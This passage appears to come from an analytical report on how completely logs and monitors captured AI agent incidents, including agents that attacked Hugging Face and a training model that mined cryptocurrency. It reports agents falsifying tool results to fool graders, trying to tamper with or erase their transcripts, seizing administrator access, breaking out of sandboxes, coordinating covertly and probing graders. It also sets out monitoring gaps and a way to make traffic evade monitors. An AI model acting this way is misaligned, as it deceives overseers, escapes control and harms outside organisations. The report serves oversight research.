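For the new collection, they drew a fresh sample of 100 messages from July 7 to July 13. This time the analyst found the exact action behind 93 of them. For about six more, it identified an agent but could not find the action. Three of those messages were written after the agent's transcript stopped, one of them about three and a half hours after. Two came from activity that was lost from the transcript when the agent's working environment was reset.

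About 99 per cent of the sampled messages came from agents with a transcript in the collection, but the transcripts recorded the posting of only 93 per cent. METR concludes that the agents in the collection produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, while the transcripts capture only a bit over 90 per cent. An investigator who quoted the 99 per cent figure as "coverage" would overstate how complete the record is, because some of those agents' transcripts have gaps.

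### How much a hundred messages can prove

A random sample can mislead by chance, and a small one can mislead badly. The usual way to express this is a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For proportions, the Wilson interval works well even when the sample is small or the share is close to 0 or 1:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

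Here p is the observed share, n is the number of messages sampled, and z is 1.96. The simpler textbook formula gives a lower limit slightly below zero for 3 out of 15, which is impossible. The Wilson intervals for the tracing tests are:

| Test | Messages traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, the investigators' search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 7% to 45% |
| First set, OpenAI's closer search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20% to 64% |
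| First set, OpenAI's larger sample | about 75 of 300 | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| Later set, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| Later set, at least the agent found | about 99 of 100 | 99% | 95% to nearly 100% |

A result of three messages out of fifteen is not enough to tell whether the first set held a tenth of the attack or two-fifths of it. OpenAI's larger sample makes it fairly certain that most of the attack was missing from it. The later set was clearly much more complete, though the data don't rule out that it lacked 14 per cent of the board's activity.

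These intervals account only for sampling error, not for searches that miss an author whose transcript is in the collection. Such misses make a record look less complete than it is, and the effect can be large. In the first test, a closer search of the same transcripts raised the count from three to six.

Errors in the other direction are more worrying, and they come from what the investigators could not sample. They drew their messages from one board, so an agent that read the board without posting could not be selected. An agent that posted a thousand messages was a thousand times as likely to be selected as an agent that posted one, so the result best describes the agents that posted most.

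Some agents also communicated outside the main message board. They used other parts of the package server, including a different board that began about five hours earlier, and exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication that went through the package server. METR found this consistent with its own understanding but did not check it carefully. METR also believes, based on scans of the transcripts, that channels beyond the server carried only a small minority of the traffic. But OpenAI selected nearly all of those transcripts by searching for traces of the main board, so a group of agents that used only some other channel could be missing from both the board and the transcripts.

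There is some doubt even about the board's contents. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the machines it ran on. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed, and they think it unlikely that deletions changed the copy much. However, they had no transcripts from the period when the agents had administrator access.

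### Capture-recapture and its main assumption

Ecologists face much the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. In symbols, with n₁ fish in the first catch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated population is

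N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Capture-recapture, a method used to estimate fish populations, can also estimate how many incidents a monitoring record misses. Suppose a transcript search finds 80 unauthorised actions, a network log shows 60, and 48 appear in both. The estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. The two records together contain 92 different actions, so about eight probably escaped both.

Message tracing is the first half of this calculation. It gives the ratio m/n₂, which estimates the share of all activity that the first record contains. In the later test, this ratio was 93 out of 100. METR did not estimate the total number of unauthorised actions, which was wise given what the second half requires.

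This method requires the two records to be independent, meaning that an action's presence in one record does not change its chance of being in the other. If bold fish swim into every trap and shy ones avoid them all, the second catch will be full of marked fish and the ecologist will wrongly conclude that she has caught most of the fish in the lake. The records will likewise seem more complete than they are when one kind of agent leaves traces everywhere and another leaves hardly any.

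This dependence was built into the later collection, because OpenAI found the transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with the board. Suppose there were 1,000 unauthorised actions. Agents that used the board took 700 of them, and the transcripts contain 651 of those, or 93 per cent. Agents that never used the board took the other 300, and the collection has none of their transcripts. Tracing messages from the board would give an estimated coverage of 93 per cent, when the true figure was about 65 per cent. Sampling 10,000 messages would narrow the interval around the estimate but would not correct the error.

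Those figures are invented. The collection was sensible for studying what happened on the board, but it would be misleading to quote 93 per cent as the share of all agent misconduct that OpenAI's records contain.

Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. If one monitoring team watches training and another watches evaluations, their lists will hardly overlap however good they are, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total. The estimate also depends on correctly matching entries across the lists. A search that finds only half of the true matches doubles the estimated population, and by that standard the jump from three authors to six would have been serious.

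Fully independent records are rare on computer systems because two logs may share a machine, a clock or an administrator. It helps to pick records that fail for different reasons. A transcript and a message stored on another server are a fairly good pair, at least until an agent gains control of that server.

### Lost and altered transcripts

Agents in these tests worked in containers, which are closed-off software environments on a shared machine. Occasionally a container was reset, which returned the agent's environment and memory to an earlier state. The transcript lost everything that had happened since that point, but any messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. One agent remarked in its reasoning on messages it had sent but could not remember sending.

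METR estimates that resets erased about 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the board. The investigators began with the resets whose length they could judge, assumed that the rest were similar, and arrived at 7.5 per cent of running time. They believe this is too high and roughly halved it, but outsiders cannot check the adjustment because the report omits the reasons, which OpenAI considers confidential.

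Message tracing offers weak support. Two of the 100 sampled messages fell into periods lost to resets, but the Wilson interval for that rate is roughly 0.6 to 7 per cent, and both messages came from the same agent. Transcripts that stopped too early account for further losses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) puts the total missing from the transcripts at around 10 per cent, which fits the investigators' own figure of "a bit over 90%" for what remains.

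A loss of 10 per cent would matter less if it were random. Some agents wanted resets because a reset would erase the recent part of a transcript, including evidence of cheating. The investigators saw no agent trigger one on purpose, although a successful attempt might have erased its own traces. They found weak circumstantial evidence that agents' experiments with tampering caused some resets. If so, the record was more likely to break off when an agent was doing something serious, and it covered a smaller share of serious events than of activity in general.

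Other transcripts were intact but partly false. At least 96 of them, a little over 7 per cent, contained tool calls that an agent had falsified. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed one word, followed by a result showing another. The recorded command had never run. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool the automated grader and rarely considered deceiving people.

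The figure of 96 is a minimum because the AI classifier that produced it missed at least one case the investigators already knew about. METR says it cannot rule out subtler falsification, which would be harder to find. Its argument against large-scale deception is that agents would probably have passed through intermediate stages between crude tests and tampering that hides itself, and the transcripts show no such stages. That seems reasonable for the period it covers. But the techniques improved considerably between July 9 and July 11, and the investigation stopped at July 13, while agents kept gaining access to OpenAI's systems until July 19.

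This seems at first to conflict with OpenAI's statement that no manipulation it observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. The investigators found falsified results in what they call the actual transcripts, and they guess that a grader checking how an agent had solved its task would have used transcripts like those.

They can be reconciled in several ways. In these runs the grader checked only for the right secret string and no chain-of-thought monitor was switched on, so there may have been no grader or monitor to read the false passages. The explanation may instead depend on what counts as changing a log. When tampering makes a tool return a false result, the log contains exactly what the tool returned, so it is wrong about what happened even though nobody edited it. OpenAI may also keep another record, made closer to the tool, which the investigators did not have.

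Only the third reading would be very reassuring. On the other two, OpenAI's statement is true but doesn't help a supervisor much in judging whether she can believe a transcript. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, so they do not discuss its wording.

### Ninety-nine per cent of what?

The missing share discussed so far is a share of something fairly definite: the activity on one message board during one week. Companies are often vaguer about what their own coverage figures include. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1 per cent of traffic escapes its monitoring. Charnock and colleagues note alongside this figure that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cyber evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. Both can be true only if OpenAI did not count those evaluations as traffic, or if they were a tiny part of it.

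The first explanation is more likely. OpenAI's incident report says that its monitoring had centred on internal coding rather than research workloads, so the 0.1 per cent probably refers to coding agents that its staff use in their daily work. The figure may well be accurate for that traffic, but it would not cover ExploitGym, which OpenAI ran with tens of thousands of agents.

The second explanation still matters because it shows how a company could include its most dangerous tests in the count and still report an excellent figure. Suppose a company has 10 million coding sessions and 50,000 evaluation runs, and it monitors 99.9 per cent of the sessions and none of the runs. Its coverage is 99.9 per cent for coding and 99.4 per cent overall, a difference few readers would notice.

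If the same activity is measured by the amount of text, coverage can fall from 99.4 to 67 per cent with no change in the monitoring. This happens if a coding session averages 50,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) and an evaluation run averages 5 million, because the evaluations then make up a third of the total. Runs that long are realistic, since many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to several million tokens.

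Running the most capable monitor on everything is expensive, so developers often apply a cheaper monitor widely and keep a stronger one for activity that looks risky. A session may count as monitored even though only the cheaper monitor processed it. If the rule for identifying risky activity is wrong, that session may have needed the stronger monitor.

An outside test at Anthropic found gaps that a single percentage would not have shown. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the company's internal monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring did not cover agents running outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it missed all subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. Because of a flaw in how the system identified the source of traffic, changing one setting could also make an internal agent's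 traffic look like a different kind, which greatly reduced its chance of being monitored. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to guess without knowing Anthropic's systems.

A coverage figure for Claude Code would have left out the other agents. If a company uses the same labels to decide what to monitor and to calculate what share it has monitored, mislabelled traffic is missing from both the monitored count and the total, so the percentage stays high.

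One remedy is to send known test activity through the live system and see whether it reaches a monitor. Charnock and colleagues include this among the checks outside evaluators could make. The tester knows how much she sent, so she can count what goes missing, but only on the routes she thinks to test. A company could also report coverage separately for evaluation runs, subagents, and agents that can reach production systems or a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which would take little effort. Separate figures would have made the zero coverage for cyber evaluations hard to miss.

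### Does 99 per cent coverage compound into failure?

McCann argues that even excellent coverage is inadequate for agents because they act so often. If a monitor covers 99 per cent of the ways an agent can affect the world, he takes each action to have a 1 per cent chance of going unwatched. The chance that all of 100 actions are watched is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one goes unwatched. After 1,000 actions that chance is 99.996 per cent.

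The arithmetic is right. But most unwatched actions are harmless, and a supervisor who wants to find out whether a run has gone wrong may need to catch only one of the bad ones. If the run contains k bad actions, her chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − cr)ᵏ

where c is coverage and r is recall. Take coverage of 99 per cent and a mediocre recall of 50 per cent. Her chance is about 50 per cent with one bad action, 97 per cent with five and 99.9 per cent with ten. The more often the agent misbehaves, the more likely she is to find out.

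The right calculation depends on the harm. If a single action can do irreversible damage, such as publishing stolen records, then k is 1 and the supervisor has only one chance to catch it. McCann asks whether a control covers every action, so his standard makes sense for such cases. If the harm builds up over many steps, as it did at Hugging Face, catching one step early may be enough to stop the rest, but it will seldom reveal everything that happened. With the same figures, the chance of catching all ten bad actions is less than one in a thousand, so a supervisor who receives one alert should assume there were other bad actions and search the stored record for them.

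Both calculations assume that misses are independent, but a monitor is usually connected to a system or it isn't. McCann's first step already glosses over this, since covering 99 per cent of the *routes* means covering 99 per cent of the *actions* only if agents spread their actions evenly over the routes. Consider a run with 100 actions, ten of them bad, and the same coverage and recall as before:

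| Where the gap is | Chance that all 100 actions are covered | Chance of catching at least one of the ten bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| Spread at random over single actions | 37% | 99.9% |
| One run in 100, chosen at random, is wholly unwatched | 99% | 98.9% |
| The run takes place on an unwatched system | 0% | 0% |

When whole runs go unwatched at random, McCann's compounding disappears, because each run is either covered completely or not at all, whatever its length. Repetition also helps the supervisor less, since even with a thousand bad actions her chance of catching at least one cannot exceed 99 per cent.

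The bottom row is close to what happened in July, when about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Chain-of-thought monitoring covered none of these evaluations, so c was zero and the chance of detection, 1 − (1 − 0)ᵏ, was zero for every k. If monitoring had covered 99.9 per cent of that activity, spread evenly, the formula would give practically no chance of missing the attack with any reasonable recall.

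A supervisor therefore learns more from a list of unwatched systems than from an average. McCann himself recommends building software in which an agent can act only through one controlled boundary, so that no such list is needed. This would prevent gaps of this kind if nothing could bypass the boundary. He acknowledges that most existing agent frameworks would need to be rebuilt to work this way.

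### Scoring whether a record is good enough

A record may include an action but lack details that investigators need, such as when it happened. For example, the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate those from moments when an agent happened to see the time, perhaps because it had asked for the date. Without these estimates, they could not have worked out the order of actions by different agents.

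*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, July 2026) presents a metric that tries to score gaps in a record. Solozobov notes that two evaluations can report the same result with very different evidence behind them. One may have kept every tool call and permission, while the other kept little more than a note that the task succeeded. He calls a decision reconstructable to the extent that someone could recover what a safety claim about it depends on from the evidence kept.

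The metric covers eight properties of a decision:

- what the agent did;
- what permission it had;
- what the monitor was shown;
- which policy was in force;
- which agent or person was responsible;
- whether someone could re-run the decision under changed conditions;
- whether the evidence is enough for the particular claim;
- whether the record would show that the agent knew it was being tested.

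Each property has a fixed list of required items, and its score is the share of those items that the record contains and ties to the decision. For the agent's action, the items are the tool, the inputs, the result and the change it made. A transcript with everything except the change scores 0.75. The headline score is the lowest score among the properties that the claim needs. If those properties score 1, 1, 0.75 and 0, the headline score is 0, although the average is 0.69. Using the lowest score is a good choice because detail about an agent's actions can't make up for not knowing whether it had permission.

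Solozobov's released program is cruder than this design. It makes twelve checks, scores each 1, 0.5 or 0, and averages the scores. He ran it on four existing traces. Two public ones, from a coding agent and a web-research agent, each scored 0.458. A log from a common evaluation tool scored 0.667, and an artificial example scored 0.833. None of the four contained everything needed for a proper re-run, and none earned the program's top rating. The two public traces had different gaps despite their equal scores. For instance, the coding trace did not identify a grader or monitor, but the web-research trace did.

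A companion program checks whether, within a single run, a named monitor scored every step in which the agent used a risky tool. In the demonstration, a run passes when the monitor scored all three such steps and fails when it scored only one of the three. According to the program's documentation, this measures coverage, not whether the monitor judged correctly. The team running the test decides which tools count as risky, so here too the result depends on which steps are counted.

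Four traces are enough to show that records differ, but they show little else about current practice. Solozobov, an independent researcher working alone, states that he chose the lists of required items himself and has not validated them. Two of the twelve checks do not concern the trace, because the person running the program supplies one answer and the program writes the other. The scores are best treated as a checklist with numbers attached. They can still help an evaluator discover before a test, rather than after an incident, that her logs leave out the times of individual actions.

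The metric also does not check whether the record is true. The auditing framework it adapts includes the integrity of evidence as a separate dimension, which has no clear counterpart among the eight properties. A falsified tool result could therefore count as present. The program can also score only the traces it is given, so one agent's transcript can score highly however many other agents have no transcript.

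## What can metadata reveal about a system that its transcripts do not?

Metadata mostly comes from the equipment an agent uses, such as the firewall its traffic crosses, the server it logs in to or the machine whose processor it runs on. These records usually contain none of the agent's reasoning, but they can show where it connected, which account it used or how fast it worked.

Metadata can imply that a system has a particular ability. If a firewall logs a connection from a supposedly sealed test machine to an outside address, then something on that machine can get out, even if the test was about something else and the transcript has a gap at that moment. A month without connections doesn't show that the system can't get out, because it may not have tried.

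### What three alerts implied about OpenAI's agents

The alerts that OpenAI received in June and July 2026 were evidence of abilities that ExploitGym was not designed to measure.

A monitoring tool can recognise a port sweep from addresses and port numbers alone. The sweep of June 27 showed that agents could reach other machines on the research network and were mapping it, but not that they could break into any of those machines.

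The July 4 outage showed only that something was producing heavy traffic. A faulty installer stuck in a loop might also have caused it.

A breakdown of the traffic would have been much better evidence, at least by the time of the second message board. METR examined the part of the rebuilt server where agents kept that board. Excluding messages, it estimated from a random sample that over 90 per cent of the entries there related to cheating on cyber tasks, and its first impression was that under 5 per cent came from ordinary use. The messages and file fragments came to about 1.1 million entries between July 8, when the board began, and the end of July 13, an average of roughly 150 a minute. Anyone who knew what a normal week looked like would probably have noticed something strange in a chart of new entries per hour, without reading any messages.

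The July 19 alert concerned unusual requests to identity services, which decide who may do what in a cloud system. A package server presumably has little reason to make such requests, so the most likely explanation was that someone else was using the server's accounts. This implied a more serious ability than mapping a network. OpenAI later confirmed that agents had regained administrator access to the server that day.

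Metadata can also reveal cooperation. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and exchanged over a thousand messages. A list of who posted and when would have been enough to show that agents in separate sandboxes were in contact.

Sometimes the only evidence left is the time at which a record stops. On the evening of July 9, an agent warned others to abandon a risky experiment on their own tools because the volunteers had all gone silent. METR checked when runs had ended and found that seven had stopped in the five minutes before the warning. No other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. The experiment had probably disabled the volunteers, who then could not record what had happened. METR did not have time to confirm this, and many more agents stopped together at some later times, so the cluster could have another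 cause.

Metadata and content can overlap. On the second board, agents wrote their messages in folder names. Companies often treat file and folder names as metadata, and a company that kept these names but discarded every file's contents would still have had most of the conversation.

### How much should one alert change a supervisor's mind?

Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 reaches the internet, and that an alert fires in 80 per cent of those runs and in 1 per cent of the others. Out of a million runs, 1,000 reach the internet and 800 of them set off the alert. The other 999,000 runs set off 9,990 alerts. The chance that a run with an alert reached the internet is therefore

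800 / (800 + 9,990) ≈ 0.074

or about 7 per cent. The alert is a good one, and it has made escape 74 times as likely as before, but harmless runs are so common that they still produce most of the alerts.

Suppose a second alert of equal strength fires on the same run. If the two alerts are independent, 640 of the 1,000 escaping runs set off both, and so do about 100 of the harmless ones. The probability of escape rises to 640 / 740, or about 87 per cent. Calculating with odds gives the same result, since each alert multiplies the odds of escape by 0.80 / 0.01, or 80.

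Independence here means that, among harmless runs, one false alarm does not make the other more likely, and that the same holds for real detections among escaping runs. Two tools that read the same network log will often fail this condition. A routine software update might cause a burst of odd connections and set off both at once, in which case the second alert mostly repeats the first. The table keeps the second alert's detection rate at 80 per cent and varies how often it fires in harmless runs that have already set off the first:

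| Second alert also fires in this share of the first alert's false alarms | Probability of escape after both alerts |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 87% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 7% |

In the bottom row, the second alert adds no information. A supervisor who sees both alerts cannot tell from them alone which row applies, but past runs can help her work it out. Independent alerts would fire together in about 1 in 10,000 harmless runs. If they have fired together in 50 out of 10,000, the third row is closer to the truth.

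The starting probability matters just as much. Anthropic found break-ins at real organisations in 6 of 141,006 runs. If escapes were that rare, one alert would raise the probability to about 0.33 per cent, and two independent alerts would raise it to 21 per cent.

How much an alert raises the chance of escape also depends on the type of test. If port sweeps are so common in hacking tests that 30 per cent of harmless runs set off the alert, an alert raises the chance of escape from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 400. So the sweep of June 27 was weak evidence by itself. Responders traced it and found a message board, which was much stronger evidence because a harmless run would hardly ever produce one.

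### How two companies discovered that they had one incident

The most useful metadata is often an identifier that appears in two places. If the same machine name or long random password turns up in two seemingly unrelated investigations, they are probably connected, whereas an odd rate of traffic has many possible causes.

Before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face had worked out by itself that an autonomous agent framework had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. It reported this in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. It had not identified the model, but it considered a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an open model without any, and concluded that either way the attacker was "bound by no usage policy". It did not list a developer's own test as a possibility. METR later attributed about 95 per cent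 of the agents to OpenAI's unreleased research model and about 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with its cyber safeguards off.

The pattern of activity had shown what kind of attacker this was, but the two companies identified the attacker only on July 20, when they compared their findings. Stolen Hugging Face credentials, an account on an outside storage service, and the hostname of OpenAI's package server all matched.

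These matches are not equally strong. Two companies will not come up with the same credential by coincidence, but two intruders can steal the same one if it is publicly exposed, as the 14 that agents found on July 10 were. OpenAI does not specify whether the two credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced were also exposed this way, and says only that the match made a single incident "possible". The storage account match has a similar weakness, because the account's login details had appeared in a public archive of pasted text and a stranger could also have used them.

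Public leaks could in principle explain both of those matches, so the two may not be independent evidence. Leaks do not easily explain the hostname, since there is no ordinary reason for the name of an OpenAI research server to appear in the records of an attack on Hugging Face. An intruder might plant a false name to mislead investigators, but OpenAI could check the name against its own logs.

The comparison happened more or less by accident, since OpenAI had got in touch only because it wanted the stolen credentials revoked. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) names this as his favourite detail.

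Hugging Face's disclosure contained no account name, hostname or network address, so other companies had nothing to search for in their own logs. If Hugging Face already had the hostname by July 16 and had shared it, OpenAI might have found the match up to four days sooner. A victim can send a hostname privately to the machine's owner, even though it has sensible reasons to publish little while it is still cleaning up and should keep stolen credentials secret.

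Access records are weak evidence of motive, even when the attacker is known. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later summary, in which the company infers that the agent broke in to cheat, expecting to find the test's reference solutions there. OpenAI describes the aim similarly. METR, which had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

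METR's reading is more convincing because most of the agents already had the secret string they needed. But either motive would lead an agent to search the same datasets and repositories, so Hugging Face could hardly have used its logs to tell which motive an agent had.

### Alibaba's firewall alerts

A case from Alibaba is more surprising than OpenAI's because nobody had asked the model to attack anything. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of ROME, a model trained to carry out long software tasks, and briefly explains how the team found that the model was doing other things during training.

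Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses a computer's processing power to earn digital coins. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

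The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system telemetry and reinforcement learning records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the model's logs for those episodes, the team found the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. *Let It Flow* reports two especially serious actions that the tasks had not called for: the agent opened a connection through which someone outside could have reached an Alibaba Cloud machine, and it diverted graphics processors to mining.

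The team needed both the firewall and the model logs. ROME's training system stored the model's requests with their full history, so the relevant text was probably already there, among a vast number of ordinary commands. The firewall held no information about the model, but the team could use it to identify which few minutes of the logs to read. The sandbox software could also report how much computing power each sandbox was using, and cryptocurrency mining uses a lot. *Let It Flow* does not mention whether anyone was monitoring this.

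A match in time between a firewall alert and a tool call is weaker evidence than a shared hostname, because a training system runs many episodes at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 episodes are running and each executes a command every 30 seconds. Any ten-second window then contains about 67 commands, so every alert will coincide with some tool call whether or not an agent caused it. To trace an alert to one episode, the team would need something more, such as the machine's address. The mention of system telemetry suggests that they had this, but there is no explanation of how they used it.

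The team's reading of the model logs is therefore the most important evidence, and outsiders have to take it on trust. In its account, the team gives no log excerpts, number of incidents, duration or rate per episode, although it says it analysed the logs statistically. It also doesn't identify the outside address or say whether anyone was at the other end of the connection. No independent investigation of the logs seems to have been published.

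An agent can also start a command without choosing its effects. ROME's programming tasks drew on more than 20,000 public code repositories, and public code sometimes contains hidden mining software. An agent that ran such code would have caused the traffic without meaning to mine anything. *Let It Flow* treats the behaviour as a spontaneous side effect of reinforcement learning and does not discuss this alternative. The outside connection is harder to explain this way, since the team writes that the agent both established and used it. The claim that the agent's actions caused the traffic is reasonably well supported, but without the commands themselves, it is much less certain that the agent decided to mine cryptocurrency.

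### What it costs to lose the times

Matching records by time requires a time for each action. METR had to reconstruct these times from the moments when an agent happened to see a clock, spacing the actions evenly between those moments.

Suppose an agent sees 14:00 on the clock, takes 50 steps and then sees 14:10. The method places the 25th step at 14:05, which is close if each step took about the same time. But if the third step was a scan that ran for eight minutes, the other 49 steps took two minutes in all and the 25th happened at about 14:09.

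To measure the error, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. They did this about 139,000 times:

| Result of the test | Error |
|---|---|
| Median | about 12 seconds |
| 90th percentile | about 1 minute |
| 99.8th percentile | under 5 minutes |
| Fifth-worst case | about 20 minutes |
| Worst case | about 9 hours |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, as METR acknowledges. Clock sightings come in clusters, and the test included a hidden time only if there was another sighting shortly before it and another shortly after. The test therefore provides little evidence about accuracy during long stretches without a clock, or at the beginning and end of a run, where the estimate has a sighting on one side at most. METR also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The clock sightings were right to within a few seconds and the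 estimates between them to within a few minutes. That is reassuring, but 20 actions are too few to reveal much about rare errors, and METR expects some estimates to be off by hours.

Timing errors matter most when investigators want to know who did something first, and matter little for a chart of activity by the hour. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool result before the agent whose method the others adopted. METR isn't sure why the earlier methods didn't spread, and one explanation it offers is that its times are wrong and those agents didn't act earlier. Another apparent case of tampering was dated to before the message board existed. METR suspects a badly wrong time, a transcript in the wrong order or a mistake by the classifier.

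The method is also biased. METR notes that agents often saw the time because of internet access they were not supposed to have. An agent that stayed in its sandbox would tend to leave fewer records of the time, so its actions would be harder to date. This caused few problems in an investigation of agents that had got out, but it would complicate any comparison with agents that had not.

OpenAI had exact times for at least some actions, since it could look up the 20 that METR requested. It told METR that recovering the rest was not feasible with the time and computing power available. A timestamp beside each action in the transcript would have added only a few bytes per action and made these lookups unnecessary.

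### What outsiders can infer from a closed model

People outside a company can sometimes draw the same kind of inferences about a model when they can only query it or watch its traffic. These leaks are unintentional, unlike the messages sent through Lampson's covert channels. Some harm the company that built the model by revealing information about it, while others expose the model's users.

The best-known leak about a model came from output probabilities. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the fact that a language model's last step turns an internal list of d numbers, h, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

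z = Wh

W is a fixed table of weights, z is the list of scores, and d is the model's internal width. Because W is fixed, the scores can vary in at most d independent ways, even though the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens and d is only a few thousand. An outsider with enough score lists can count those independent ways and so learn d.

Carlini and colleagues used the information about token probabilities that commercial interfaces returned at the time to recover the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. This cost under $20 and showed that the models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. The researchers also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block or limit the technique. Width is only indirect evidence of what a model can do, because it roughly indicates size, which roughly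 indicates ability.

Response times can leak information about both the model and its users. Many providers cache the partly processed text of recent prompts so that they can answer repeated prompts faster. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) compared response times for prompts that should have been cached with times for new ones. The two sets of times should look alike if a provider has no cache. Statistical tests showed that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared a cache across all their users, so a stranger could in principle find out whether someone else had recently sent a particular prompt.

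The same tests showed that an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, processes each token using the tokens before it and none after it. OpenAI had not made this public. The model responded faster when only the beginning of a prompt matched an earlier one, which is possible only if it processes tokens this way.

Several providers changed their caching after Gu and colleagues told them the results, for example by no longer sharing caches between customers. This protects users but does not hide the model's design, because customers can still time their own repeated prompts.

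An eavesdropper on the network can learn about a conversation from its metadata without having an account. AI services usually send their answers piece by piece, and encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or the gaps between packets. Weiss and colleagues had already shown that packet sizes can reveal the length of each token. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a study from Microsoft, used the sequence of sizes and gaps to guess the topic of a user's prompt, even with providers that send several tokens together.

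The researchers trained classifiers to pick out conversations on one sensitive topic, such as money laundering, and tested them on 28 models. They then estimated how well the classifiers would work if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. For many of the models, the classifier found 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations without flagging any others.

That is a demanding claim at such a low base rate. If a classifier finds 10 per cent of the target conversations, a false-positive rate of just 1 in 100,000 makes half of its flags wrong. The mix of networks, languages and ways of asking in real traffic might well push the rate that high. But an eavesdropper who wants a list of people to investigate further may not mind being wrong half the time.

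*Whisper Leak* tested three defences: adding random padding, sending tokens in larger groups and inserting dummy packets. Each made the guesses less accurate, but none stopped them entirely. OpenAI, Microsoft and some other providers have since begun to add filler of random length to streamed answers. The filler uses some bandwidth, but a provider's own supervisors can still log the true lengths and times on their side of the connection.

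## What does the system under test learn about how it is watched?

An agent can also learn about its supervisors, which matters because a record of its behavior is most useful when the agent would have behaved much the same if it were not being recorded. Drivers slow down for a speed camera they know about, so its photographs are accurate but show little about how fast people drive on the rest of the road.

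A monitoring channel has to send evidence out of the sandbox without letting the agent learn about the monitoring. The agent can learn about it through services it shares with others, published descriptions of the test, and training on the monitor's findings.

### Signs of other agents on a shared server

Users of OpenAI's package server, which had no role in supervision, could see traces of what other users had fetched. METR found that these traces let agents notice others working in separate sandboxes before any of them had exchanged a message. METR paraphrases one agent as reasoning that the traces were important.

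The agents had learned that OpenAI was testing many of them at once, so a stuck agent could turn to the others for help. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible and reasoned that others might be working on the same one.

Agents then used the board to learn about the grading. An agent normally stops after submitting its answer, so it can't use anything it might learn from what happens next. Some agents arranged for information about the grader to reach the board after they had submitted, so the group could study the grader even though each agent would be graded only once.

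Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Giving each run its own package store would also hide the agents from one another, though someone would have to maintain all those stores.

### A grader that did not exist

The agents' instructions told them to use one specific flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. The agents also read the paper that ExploitGym's developers had published about the benchmark. They concluded from it that a model would read their transcripts, look for the first appearance of the secret string and decide whether they had obtained it properly, but OpenAI had not built that check.

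The belief changed much of what they did. Agents that had seen the string called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the transcript to give them away, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at it. Recruiters on the board pressed poisoned agents to try experiments that might ruin their own runs, arguing that these agents had no score left to lose. At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and the share was near 50 per cent by some looser counts. The agents' search for clues about the grader also led them to Hugging Face.

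A mistaken belief about monitoring can change behaviour as much as monitoring itself. If the agents had known that nobody would check their methods, they could have submitted the string and received full marks. OpenAI's test result would have been worthless, but the agents would have had much less reason to attack anyone. To predict an agent's behaviour, an evaluator needs to know both the rules and what the agent believes they are.

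The agents worked hard to disguise their actions but showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought, although a grader with the full transcript would have seen both. One asked itself whether "our thoughts" were necessarily logged. METR isn't sure why the agents treated the two differently. It suggests that because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, the agents may have learned that graders ignore them. Much of what investigators know about the agents' motives comes from this reasoning.

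### Planting opposite beliefs

One incident cannot show how much of the agents' behaviour came from their beliefs, because nobody ran the same agents with different beliefs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did roughly this. The researchers trained each of two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbook passages about what graders reward.

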